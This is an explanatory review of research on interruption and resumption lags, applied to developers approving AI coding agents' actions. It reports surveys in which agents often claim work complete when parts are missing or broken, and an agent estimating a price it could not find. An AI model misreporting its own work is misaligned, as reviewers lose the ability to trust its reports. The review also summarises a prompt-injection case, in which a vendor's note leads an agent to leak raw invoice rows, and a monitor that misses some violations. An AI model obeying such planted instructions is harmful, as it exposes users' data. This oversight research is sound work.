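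How long the slowness lasts probably depends on the task. With the video recorder, people clicked faster once they had resumed, taking 0.51 seconds between clicks in interrupted trials and 0.95 in uninterrupted ones. Measured against their pace in the same trials, the first click was delayed by about a full second, not 0.6. They may have hurried to make up for lost time, or the interruptions may have cut short the longest pauses and so kept them out of the average.

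In his doctoral thesis, Monk tested whether people work slowly after returning to a task because the interruption forces them to work from memory for a while before they go back to the quicker method of working from what they see. The experiment did not support this explanation.

At an approval checkpoint, the reviewer's answer may be her only action on the agent's task, so there may be no later actions for the interruption to slow. When she returns to her own document, however, she has many sentences to write, and measuring only the half minute before the first one could miss much of the lost time.

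### Resuming in the wrong place

The lags also exclude incorrect resumptions. Monk and colleagues discarded first clicks that departed from a participant's usual order, and Radović and Manzey timed only correct answers. In the second video-recorder experiment, the share of first clicks that were wrong rose from 2% after 3 seconds away to 10% after 38 or 58 seconds.

Errors were far more common in the eight-question task, where the screen gave no help. Without interruptions, students skipped or repeated a question about 1 to 2% of the time. That rate rose to 7% on the first answer after a 6-second interruption and 22% after a 30-second one. The 3.7-second figure therefore excludes the 22% of returns in which students made an error.

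Even a very short interruption can cause such errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a similar task with seven questions, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. The U question asked whether a character was underlined or italic. After L, students started again at U. About every six answers, they had to type a few characters into a box before continuing.

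Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and the rate of sequence errors on the next answer rose from 1.8% to 5.8%. Typing two took 2.8 seconds, and the rate rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. Students lost their place more often, but they were no more likely to make a mistake when they were on the correct step.

This was barely noticeable in their speed. The first answer took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruption, compared with 2.73 seconds normally. The shorter, three-second interruption had no effect on speed, so anyone measuring only the lag would have concluded that it was harmless.

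Memory decay is a poor explanation for errors after such a short break. Typing two characters took the students no longer than answering one of the questions, so their memory of their place was not much older than it would have been without the interruption. Altmann and colleagues propose that attending to one step makes the next easier to retrieve, and that an interruption disrupts this process by drawing attention elsewhere.

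Both errors and speed were back to normal by the second answer. The scoring method partly explains the result for errors. Altmann and colleagues judged each answer by the one before it, so if a student resumed at the wrong question and carried on from there, only the first answer counted as an error, even if the student never returned to the right place.

Most earlier studies had found the opposite pattern, with clear delays and few or no extra errors. Hodgetts and Jones, for instance, found that interruptions did not reliably reduce accuracy on the disk puzzle. Altmann and colleagues suggest that richer displays let people take the time to work out where they were.

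A reviewer can also lose her place by misjudging how far the agent has got. The web-shop developer might assume that the script for copying the old delivery dates has already run. She would then see no harm in deleting the old column, which holds the only copy of those dates. Nobody has measured how often reviewers make this kind of mistake.

Some places in a task are easier to return to than others. In the eight-question task, the memory aid was the made-up German word WORTKLAU, from the words for "word" and "theft". For a second experiment, Radović and Manzey taught twenty new students the same questions but hyphenated the word as WORT-KLAU. These students took 2.0 seconds to resume after an interruption at the hyphen, compared with 3.2 seconds elsewhere. After 30-second interruptions, they resumed at the wrong question 8% of the time if they had stopped at the hyphen, compared with 22%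 across all positions. The clear boundary seems to have helped, since the memory aid in the first experiment had helped students learn the task faster but had not reduced their lags or errors overall.

### Why agent review may take longer

The participants had practiced their tasks, and each task had an obvious next action. People programmed the video recorder in such a regular order that Monk and colleagues could treat any departure from it as an error. In the other task, the spelling of "unravel" gave the order of the questions. The developer has never seen the request to change the orders database, so even if she remembers her place, she still has to work out how to answer it.

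Practice may still help reviewers handle interruptions. In the tank-planning experiment by Trafton and colleagues, participants who got no warning before an interruption resumed faster as the sessions went on. Hodgetts and Jones found no such improvement in three of their four experiments. But even a reviewer who becomes very good at switching will usually face a different decision each time.

The time away was also much shorter than most gaps in agent work. The longest interruption in the video-recorder experiments lasted 58 seconds, and the developer's gap is 32 times as long. Participants knew they would return soon, and they alternated between the same two tasks. A reviewer may have read email, joined a meeting and answered another agent before returning. Laboratory data on interruption length can't show whether the effects of those activities add up or whether the last activity matters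 most.

Finally, participants came back to the screen they had left. The disks were still on the same pegs, and the video-recorder software put the cursor back where it had been, which Monk and colleagues call a powerful cue to the next action. In separate puzzle experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006, *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*) changed visual cues that students had seen just before leaving, and the students found it harder to retrieve their goal.

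*Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* uses a main task that continues while the participant is away. Participants tracked certain dots among others that looked the same. The longer the interruption, the longer they took to resume and the fewer dots they identified. After a 30-second interruption, they identified 2.53 dots on average, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. A reviewer has an advantage over these participants because she can normally read a record of what the agent has done.

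## Lags measured in offices and programming

Field studies of interrupted work report delays of about 10 to 25 minutes, while laboratory experiments report seconds. Office tasks are larger, people stay away from them longer, and they usually do several other things before coming back. But the biggest reason for the difference is that most field studies measure something other than resumption lag. Some start timing when a person leaves the task, and others stop timing long after the person has resumed work. None of the participants in these studies were reviewing an AI agent's work.

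### How long office workers stay away

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services. An observer shadowed each person for about three days and noted the time of every activity to the second. The researchers grouped the activities into "working spheres", their term for units of work with a common purpose, such as fixing a problem with a client's application. People spent an average of 11 minutes in a sphere before they switched or something interrupted them.

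They returned to 77% of interrupted work on the same day, on average 25 minutes and 26 seconds after leaving it. In between, they worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres, which at 11 minutes each would take about 25 minutes. Other work could therefore account for nearly the whole delay. This estimate is rough because the 11-minute average excludes personal breaks and administrative chores, but it suggests that people spent little of the delay trying to remember what they had been doing.

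The measurement also ended too early to capture the resumption lag, because it stopped once the person was working in the interrupted sphere again. If an analyst reopened a spreadsheet and needed two minutes to work out where she had left off, those two minutes would presumably have come after the 25 minutes.

The average is also a poor guide to a typical return. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences must have pulled the average up. People took 21 minutes when they went back on their own initiative, as they did 90% of the time, and 62 minutes when a colleague's call or visit brought them back. An agent's request resembles the colleague's call, but the longer time doesn't mean that requests make people slow to return, because someone who goes back after ten minutes gives her colleagues little time to remind her.

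The interviews give more detail about the lag itself, but no timings. One worker sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again. Others did something else until they remembered. Mark and colleagues point out that a blinking cursor after the last typed word can take a writer straight back to her place, but after opening other windows she may not remember which document she was working on. Intervening tasks probably matter more than the time away, which adds very little to the lag on the laboratory curve.

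### The origin of "23 minutes and 15 seconds"

Popular productivity advice often includes the claim that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to refocus after an interruption. The figure may have first appeared in print in a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark. Asked how long it takes to get back to work after an interruption, Mark said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and that they did about two other tasks first.

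The figure is therefore a time until return, like the 25 minutes and 26 seconds in the 2005 paper. The two figures probably differ because they come from different samples. Mark told Gallup that her team had shadowed 36 people, and *Managing currents of work* (González and Mark, 2005) describes a study of 36 information workers at two companies.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) does not contain the figure. It describes a laboratory experiment in which 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager with a full inbox. They answered 12 emails without interruptions and 12 more in each of two conditions in which a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes.

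Participants worked faster when the supervisor interrupted them with questions. Not counting the interruptions, they took 20.3 minutes when the questions concerned human resources, 20.6 minutes when they concerned something else, and 22.8 minutes when there were no interruptions. Interrupted participants wrote slightly shorter emails with no more errors. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

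Mark and colleagues did not time how long people took to resume. They suggest that participants may have been slow just after each interruption and then hurried to make up for it. Even so, their results rule out a 23-minute recovery from every interruption. With recoveries that long, ten interruptions would have added nearly four hours for each participant, but participants finished the emails in about 20 minutes. The office workers, who switched or stopped every 11 minutes on average, would also hardly ever have been focused.

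The mistake matters for anyone deciding how often an agent should stop. A manager who counted 23 minutes and 15 seconds of lost time for each of six approvals a day would estimate a daily loss of about 2 hours and 20 minutes, but the reviewer would have spent most of that time on other work.

### Alerts on office computers

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) came closer to timing the return to a task. For two weeks, they used software on the computers of 27 people at Microsoft to log email and instant-message alerts, open windows and every switch between windows. They then divided the time after each alert into three phases.

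The preparation phase lasted until the person switched to the email or messaging program. People switched within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts and 71% of message alerts, typically after about two seconds. For the remaining alerts, they took an average of 7 minutes and 32 seconds for email and 8 minutes and 48 seconds for messages. This delay is the closest measure in these studies to an agent's notice delay. Iqbal and Horvitz think people made the later switches mostly on their own initiative, so some may have been routine inbox checks.

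The diversion came next and lasted until the person returned to any of the windows she had left. It averaged 9 minutes and 33 seconds after an email alert and 8 minutes after a message. People often used the break to read and write other email. If a reviewer did the same after answering an agent, a ten-second approval might keep her from her own document for several minutes.

In the resumption phase, people returned to the suspended task. Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed when the person had spent more than 15 seconds in its application. Resumption took about 16 minutes on average after email alerts and 11 to 12 minutes after messages.

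Those times look like very long resumption lags, and Iqbal and Horvitz interpret them as evidence that people have difficulty resuming. They say people spent part of the time cycling through several suspended applications. During this phase, people switched windows between 2 and 2.6 times a minute, compared with 0.8 before the alert. They may have been searching for the right window during some of that switching, but they could also have been working on other tasks.

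The 15-second rule can lengthen the phase further. Suppose a programmer looks at her code for ten seconds, reads the documentation for a minute and goes back to the code for another ten seconds. She has resumed her task, but neither look at the code is long enough to count under the rule. Before the alerts, people stayed in one application for less than a minute on average, so they may often have gone some time without a long stay in a particular window. Iqbal and Horvitz did not subtract that ordinary delay, whereas Trafton and colleagues did subtract the ordinary pauses in their tank-planning experiment.

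After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing. Those cases alone would push the overall average above 32 minutes, which is higher than the reported averages, so Iqbal and Horvitz must have left those cases out or counted returns differently.

Their comparison of window visibility is easier to interpret. People returned sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to windows that were less than 25% visible, and several participants said that seeing the suspended window had prompted them to go back. New windows often cover old ones, which helps explain why an office worker can be away from a task for so long after a short interruption. In most laboratory experiments, the software brings the main task back automatically.

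### The first edit of a programming session

Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, studied work much closer to reviewing a coding agent. They analyzed recordings of about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 programmers. Because they expected recovery in programming to take minutes, they measured "edit lag", the time between returning to a task and making the first edit. They split sessions wherever recorded activity stopped for 15 minutes or more.

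Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. Almost a third of the sessions that lasted at least a minute contained no edits, so edit lag can't be measured for them.

The most detailed recordings came from 12 programmers at one company. Before their first edit, they visited an average of seven methods or classes, which are named blocks of code. They started editing without going anywhere else in only 7.5% of sessions. In 17% of sessions they went back to the method they had last edited, and 35% of those first edits came within a minute, compared with 16% when they visited other places first.

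This is where the size of the task makes a difference. Someone programming a video recorder can see everything relevant on one screen and an index card, but the state of a program is spread over many files. If a programmer spends 20 seconds in each of seven places, she needs more than two minutes just to look at them. (The 20 seconds is illustrative.)

Programmers also looked at a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of sessions, errors and warnings in 9%, and the history of the code in 4%. In three-quarters of the sessions in which they checked tasks or errors, they took more than 30 minutes to make their first edit. Parnin and Rugaber suspect that these programmers were planning their work or resolving problems with their setup, in which case the delay was part of their work.

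They treat their figures as an upper bound because the recordings don't show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or starting a new one. Someone who reads unfamiliar code for 40 minutes before fixing a new bug has an edit lag of 40 minutes but no resumption lag. Even on an old task, a programmer may resume work by running a test long before making an edit. A programmer may also have spent the "break" searching the web for code examples for the same task.

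A reviewer may approve a change without editing anything, so her work at a checkpoint resembles the reading that programmers did before their first edit. Her reading time would include recall, catch-up and much of her judgement, and the recordings don't show how long each takes.

Parnin and Rugaber also found that programmers rarely wrote down small steps. In November 2008, 11,206 users of one programming tool opened a task list, but only 22 created a subtask. Programmers may have kept such notes on paper. If not, they had to remember their detailed plans or work them out again from the code, like the web-shop developer who hadn't written down her fact about the warehouse.

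### Recovery times quoted for coding agents

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, argue that a coding agent should weigh the benefit of interrupting a developer against the disruption it causes. To show that the disruption can be large, they quote recovery times of 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. They attribute both ranges to a 2024 study, *Breaking the Flow*, by "Meyer et al."

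*Breaking the Flow*, by Ma, Huang and Leach, does not support the two ranges of recovery times for which it is cited. Ma and colleagues measured stress and the total time on each task, but not recovery times, and neither range appears in their results. Pop-up messages and visitors interrupted 20 computer science students as they wrote part of a tic-tac-toe game, answered questions about short pieces of code, and tested and reviewed a data structure. None of the tasks involved architecture or security.

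Ma and colleagues found that some interruptions slowed students down. A pop-up that seemed to come from the professor in charge added about 164.5 seconds to a code comprehension problem. That probably includes the time students spent reading and answering the message, because the researchers mention subtracting only the visitors' interruptions. They report the same figure for a second pop-up, but it doesn't match the standard error and p-value given with it, so it may be a misprint.

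Their results also do not support the idea that harder tasks need longer recovery. Interruptions added 230 seconds to the easiest comprehension problem and 24 seconds to the hardest, though the 24-second increase could easily be due to chance.

The code review task most resembles an approval checkpoint, since students accepted or rejected seven small changes. Neither pop-ups nor visitors alone had a significant effect. Among students who saw an advertisement pop-up, those who also had a visitor finished about 30 minutes sooner than those who didn't. With only 20 students, this difference is more likely noise than a benefit of visitors.

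The 10–15 minutes probably come from *Programmer Interrupted*, Parnin's summary of his research on recorded sessions. He writes that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after they resume work. This is an edit lag for programming in general, so it has the same problems as the original data and isn't specific to bug fixes. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* also credits the Duke and Vanderbilt study with the 10–15 minutes, along with 30–45 minutes to recover the full context. The origin of the 30–60 minutes is unclear, so that range needs a source before anyone uses it.

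Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that an agent should learn how disruptive interruptions are for each developer, and they warn that findings about real-time interruptions may not apply to agent messages. Their model uses neither time range, so the bad citation doesn't undermine their argument. But a designer who took the 30–60 minutes literally might build an agent that almost never asks about security, where developers particularly want it to check in.

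### Which figures apply to a checkpoint

Most of these figures are better evidence about a developer's return to her own document, which is unchanged when she comes back, than about her return to the agent's task. All the uses in the last column are analogies from other work.

| Figure | What it times | Part of a checkpoint it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| 25 min 26 s (Mark and colleagues, office workers) | From leaving a task to working on it again the same day | The gap, or time away from the reviewer's own work; not the lag |
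| 23 min 15 s (Gallup interview) | The same, probably in a larger sample | The same |
| 20.3 and 20.6 min, against 22.8 min uninterrupted (Mark and colleagues, email experiment) | Answering 12 emails, minus interruptions | The pace of the reviewer's own work between requests |
| About 2 s for quick responses, 7.5 to 9 min for the rest (Iqbal and Horvitz) | From an alert to opening the email or messaging program | Notice delay |
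| 8 to 9.5 min (Iqbal and Horvitz) | From that switch to the return to any suspended window | Time away from the reviewer's own work after a request |
| 11 to 16.5 min (Iqbal and Horvitz) | From the first sign of return to more than 15 s in the suspended application | Settling back into the reviewer's own work, mixed with other tasks |
| Under 1 min in 10% of sessions, over 30 min in about 30% (Parnin and Rugaber) | From the start of a programming session to the first edit | A loose upper bound on resuming the reviewer's own code |
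| 10–15 min (*Programmer Interrupted*) | The same, as a single range | The same |
| About 164.5 s (Ma and colleagues) | Extra time on a code comprehension problem with a pop-up | Total time a notification costs the reviewer's own work |
| 30–60 min (Bui and Evangelopoulos) | Nothing that the cited study measured | None |

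## Catching up on steps the reviewer did not perform

Unlike most of the office workers and programmers in those studies, a reviewer also has to catch up on work the agent did while she was away. Nobody seems to have timed this catch-up separately after a real absence. The closest figures come from people who judged an agent's work without having left it first. They took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to judge one proposed action, depending on how much context the screen showed, and nearly four minutes on average to judge a finished piece of web research.

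### Recalling, catching up and connecting

After recalling her instructions and catching up on the agent's work, the web-shop developer still has to work out what the two mean for the request in front of her. This step is easy to overlook because each fact can look harmless on its own. For example, she has to notice that the request would delete the old column before the script that copies its dates has run.

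*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer will probably approve the request if they have forgotten the restriction or don't know where the file came from.

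Developers report trouble both remembering their own work and catching up on what their agents did. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 developers who had run several coding agents at once. Eleven said they struggled to recall what they had already accomplished, and 15 reported difficulty reconstructing the agents' decisions. In separate interviews, one developer said they "couldn't even remember" what they had told Copilot.

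Forgotten instructions are usually quick to reread, but the agent's work may be far too long to read in full. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. At those rates, 25 minutes of nonstop output would take roughly two hours and 40 minutes to three hours and 40 minutes to read. Agents spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish, but even a quarter of that output would take at least 40 minutes to read. The developer therefore has to choose what to read before she knows which parts matter.

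A reviewer could avoid some catch-up by watching the agent work, but the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 12 of them at one company, rarely monitored agents in real time. One developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level", and another compared reviewing it to reading someone else's handwriting.

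Some of these developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed unrelated parts of the code. If the web-shop developer rejects the deletion, she may have to catch up again a few minutes later, possibly on more than the command she rejected.

### Returning to a task that has moved on

*Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021) examined which abilities help people return to a task that has changed. The 110 participants tracked five red dots among seven black ones. In most trials, arithmetic problems then hid the moving dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds. When the display returned, every dot was black and still, and participants had to pick out the five that had been red.

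Labonté and Vachon also tested working memory and visual search separately. In the working memory test, participants memorized sequences of letters while checking sums. In the visual search test, they looked for an F among similar letters as fast as they could. Scores on the two tests were unrelated.

People with better working memory identified slightly more dots, about 0.12 more out of five for someone one standard deviation above average, and this advantage was about the same at every gap length. Labonté and Vachon had expected it to shrink after longer gaps, because the remembered positions would be more out of date. They suggest that it didn't because the dots moved too slowly to get far from their old positions. The fastest could still travel almost a third of the display's width in 30 seconds, so even a rather outdated memory may have helped.

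Faster visual search was instead related to resuming sooner after the longer interruptions. A person one standard deviation faster at searching started about 0.24 seconds earlier after a 15-second interruption and 0.31 seconds earlier after a 30-second one. The evidence for this relation was weak after a 5-second interruption, and fast searchers answered no sooner than others when there was no interruption. Working memory didn't predict the resumption lag after any interruption.

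This looks like a modest shift from remembering to searching as the gap grows. Lags also varied more after longer gaps, and relative to that variation, visual search mattered about equally at 15 and 30 seconds. Memory and visual search abilities together explained only about 6% of the differences in lag.

At least for speed, the results fit Salvucci's view that people resume many tasks by reconstructing them from the screen. They also suggest that a reviewer's memory could affect whether she answers correctly without affecting how long she takes, in which case timing her return would not show what she had forgotten. The comparison is loose because the participants had no record of where the dots had gone, while a reviewer can usually look up what the agent did.

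### Approval decisions with more and less context

In an approval study published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested how getting more or less of that record affects reviewers. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, making 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions were unsafe. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

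The most basic interface showed only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth showed the same facts as the log, organized by consequence. In the invoice example, it showed a quotation of the restriction and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the events supporting that statement. The reviewer had to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

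| What the screen showed | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Plus exact arguments | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Plus restriction and full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Reviewers who saw only the bare prompt answered fastest and made the worst decisions. They took less than half as long as reviewers who had the log, and they approved more than half of the unsafe actions. They were quick because they had little to read, and their comprehension scores show that many didn't understand the situation. Response time alone is therefore a poor way to judge an approval screen, since it would favor the bare prompt.

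The median time with the log was about 22 seconds longer than with the bare prompt. This difference is the nearest available estimate of how long it takes to catch up on a short agent task, but it is rough. The participants had not set these tasks, left them and come back, so they had no instructions of their own to recall. The times also include both catching up and making a judgement, and more facts can lengthen both.

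The third interface added both the restriction and the history. Unsafe approvals fell from 43.3% to 32.5%, but the study can't show which addition helped. Which one helped matters for a reviewer who set the task herself, because she once knew the restriction but has never seen the history. If seeing the restriction produced most of the improvement, a one-line reminder of her own instructions would give her much of the benefit of a long log.

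It is also uncertain whether organizing the facts helps. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the organized version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence on speed is a little stronger, with reviewers deciding about 5.4 seconds faster when they used the organized version (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). They found the two versions about equally demanding.

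Organizing the facts made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version. The numbers are small, but connecting the facts is hardest in these cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

The participants could also rely on the statements they read, because the researchers had prepared the scenarios. In real use, software would have to trace where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, and it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who depended on it to catch up could easily approve violations it missed.

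Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests, which changes the value of the extra reading. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, showing the full log instead of the bare prompt would prevent one unsafe approval in about 440 requests. Over those requests, reviewers would spend about two and three-quarter more hours reading and wrongly refuse about 18 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile for commands that delete customer data, but not for changes to a test file.

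### Approving without catching up

Some prompts make catch-up nearly impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains. A reviewer would have to open the script to learn what it does, no matter how carefully they read the prompt.

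People may also check less because they feel the system has understood them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock, rather than agent approvals. The half who first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences spent 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who answered none.

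Some of that saving could have been harmless, since the questions may have familiarized participants with the choice. But participants also accepted more recommendations that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. A coding agent's clarifying question might have the same effect on the developer's next approval, though nobody has tested that.

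In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

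General carelessness doesn't seem to explain why developers approve agent actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to explain it either. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

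The effort of catching up is a plausible reason. In the same survey, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Relying on the agent's own account is risky, because 41% said agents often reported a task complete when parts were missing or broken. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several types of risky action without question, including destructive commands. A list of changes may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to read changes and to question commands.

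These answers are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The survey shows that many approvals happen without close review, but it had no question about how long developers had been away before they approved. We therefore can't tell how many of these reviewers had lost track of the task, and some may have been watching the agent all along.

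### Missing errors in a long record

A reviewer who reads the record can still miss what matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people at a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and leaves a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots.

In one study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, so they had to move between them. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. That happened in six attempts. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three went on to find the right answer.

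Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. One said that after failing to check it immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". The researchers didn't time these returns.

The other two studies asked people to imagine that they had set a task and were returning to find it finished. In one, participants judged the agent's answers using different summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a similar shortcut among developers, who treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.

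In the final study, 12 new participants used both the ordinary trace and an improved version that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. They took an average of 233 seconds per answer and judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace, compared with 221 seconds and 77% with the improved one. With so few people, neither difference is reliable. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the improved version (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The interval for that difference only just excludes zero, but the result is a reason to test whether a clear summary makes people think they have caught up when they haven't.

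A long review doesn't show that the reviewer caught up, though a quick approval can mean that she never did. With the ordinary trace, people who caught a wrong answer spent 271 seconds on it, and people who missed the error spent 252. With the improved version, the times were 230 and 234 seconds.

These reviews took about six times as long as decisions with the full log in the study by Hossain and colleagues. This seems to be mainly because people had more to check. They were judging a complete answer based on several websites, and some repeated part of the research themselves. The reviews also had a soft limit of five minutes, so people might have taken longer without it. Again, nobody had been away, and the times include judging the answer as well as catching up. The times are a better guide to reviewing finished work than to approving a single command.

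### What an agent needs when it takes over

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured something similar to catch-up more precisely in AI agents. They stopped a coding agent partway through 75 programming tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. They counted agents' steps rather than the seconds a person takes, but the second agent starts in roughly the same position as a colleague reviewing a task she didn't set.

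One study compared what happened when a second agent took over a task with only the files, and when it also had the first agent's full record or one of two kinds of notes. The comparison covered 181 stopping points. For one of the three models that took over, the median number of actions and tool responses was 99 with the files alone, 41 with the full record and 53 with free-form notes. Across all three models, the extra context cut that number by 20 to 59%. It raised the share of tasks solved by only 1 to 15 percentage points, and some of those gains could be due to chance.

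Agents that received only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had just changed the code in response to a failed test. The files contained the change but no record of which test had failed or why the agent had chosen that fix. A human reviewer would face the same problem if she saw only the edited code.

However, the context that works best for an agent may not suit a person. The full record saved the most steps, but it added about 80,000 characters to the median starting prompt. At 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly an hour to read that much ordinary prose. The free-form notes added about 2,600 characters, which the same person could read in two minutes.

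## Whether more frequent checkpoints cost more

A reviewer who checks on an agent more often has less to recall and read each time. The few studies that compare checkpoint frequencies mostly find that each return takes less time, or about the same time, when returns are more frequent. Any saving per return is usually too small to offset the extra returns, so the total time spent on them rises. Frequent checks can still save time overall if they catch an agent's mistakes early.

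### Interruptions every 10 or every 30 seconds

Monk (2004), in *The Effect of Frequent Versus Infrequent Interruptions on Primary Task Resumption*, compared two groups of twelve students who were programming the simulated video recorder. The recorder disappeared every 10 seconds for one group and every 30 seconds for the other. Each time, the students followed the airplane symbol for 5 seconds before the recorder came back. The frequently interrupted group resumed in 1.58 seconds on average, and the other group took 2.07 seconds. Monk had expected the opposite, because frequent interruptions would leave more suspended goals competing in memory.

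Shorter gaps can't explain this, because everyone was away for 5 seconds each time. More frequent approval checkpoints would normally also shorten the gaps. That should reduce the lag a little further, since Monk and colleagues found that people resumed faster after shorter interruptions.

However, the frequent group spent more time resuming in total. The software interrupted these students 4.68 times per show on average and the infrequent group 1.32 times, so the two groups spent about 7.4 and 2.7 seconds per show on resuming. The frequent group clicked the wrong button on 5.9% of returns and the infrequent group on 10.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. If those rates are right, the frequent group still made about twice as many of these errors per show (0.28 against 0.13) because it was interrupted more often.

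The extra returns didn't make the whole task detectably slower. Excluding the interruptions themselves, the frequent group took 50.6 seconds to program a show and the infrequent group took 54.2, which is not a reliable difference. With only twelve people in each group, a slowdown of a few seconds could easily have gone undetected.

### Why the frequent group resumed faster

Monk suggests that rapid switching led students to rehearse their place while they followed the airplane, which took little thought. Students who were rarely interrupted had less reason to do so. He did not test this, and he warns that frequent interruptions might be harmful if the other task were harder and the timing less predictable. Both conditions apply to the web-shop developer, who is busy writing and doesn't know when the next request will come.

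Practice is another possible explanation, because over twelve shows the frequent group returned to the recorder about 56 times and the infrequent group about 16. But the tank-planning and disk-puzzle experiments produced conflicting results on whether practice shortens the lag.

Monk's doctoral thesis has more data on the question, although none of its four experiments compared frequencies directly. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, used the same recorder and mostly the same 5-second airplane task, with interruptions at different rates. Putting the results side by side gives a rough comparison, since each experiment had different students:

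| How often the recorder disappeared | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 1.46 s |
| Every 10 seconds (two experiments) | 1.58 s and 1.78 s |
| Every 30 seconds | 2.07 s |
| Once per show, after 10 seconds | 1.98 s |
| Once per show, after 30 seconds | 2.11 s |

The pattern is fairly consistent. The last two rows come from the same students and don't differ reliably, so the timing of an interruption probably doesn't explain the difference between the frequent and infrequent groups.

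The last experiment in the thesis also suggests a possible mechanism. Students who only had to keep clicking the same button resumed in 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.46 seconds in the ordinary task and 1.58 seconds when they had few chances to repeat a click. Monk attributes this to repeated use, which keeps a goal active according to the memory-for-goals model. If so, a reviewer who returns to an agent's task every five minutes might keep its main goals fresher in mind than one who returns once an hour. If the earlier requests reminded the developer of the warehouse, she would have thought about it several times before the deletion request arrived.

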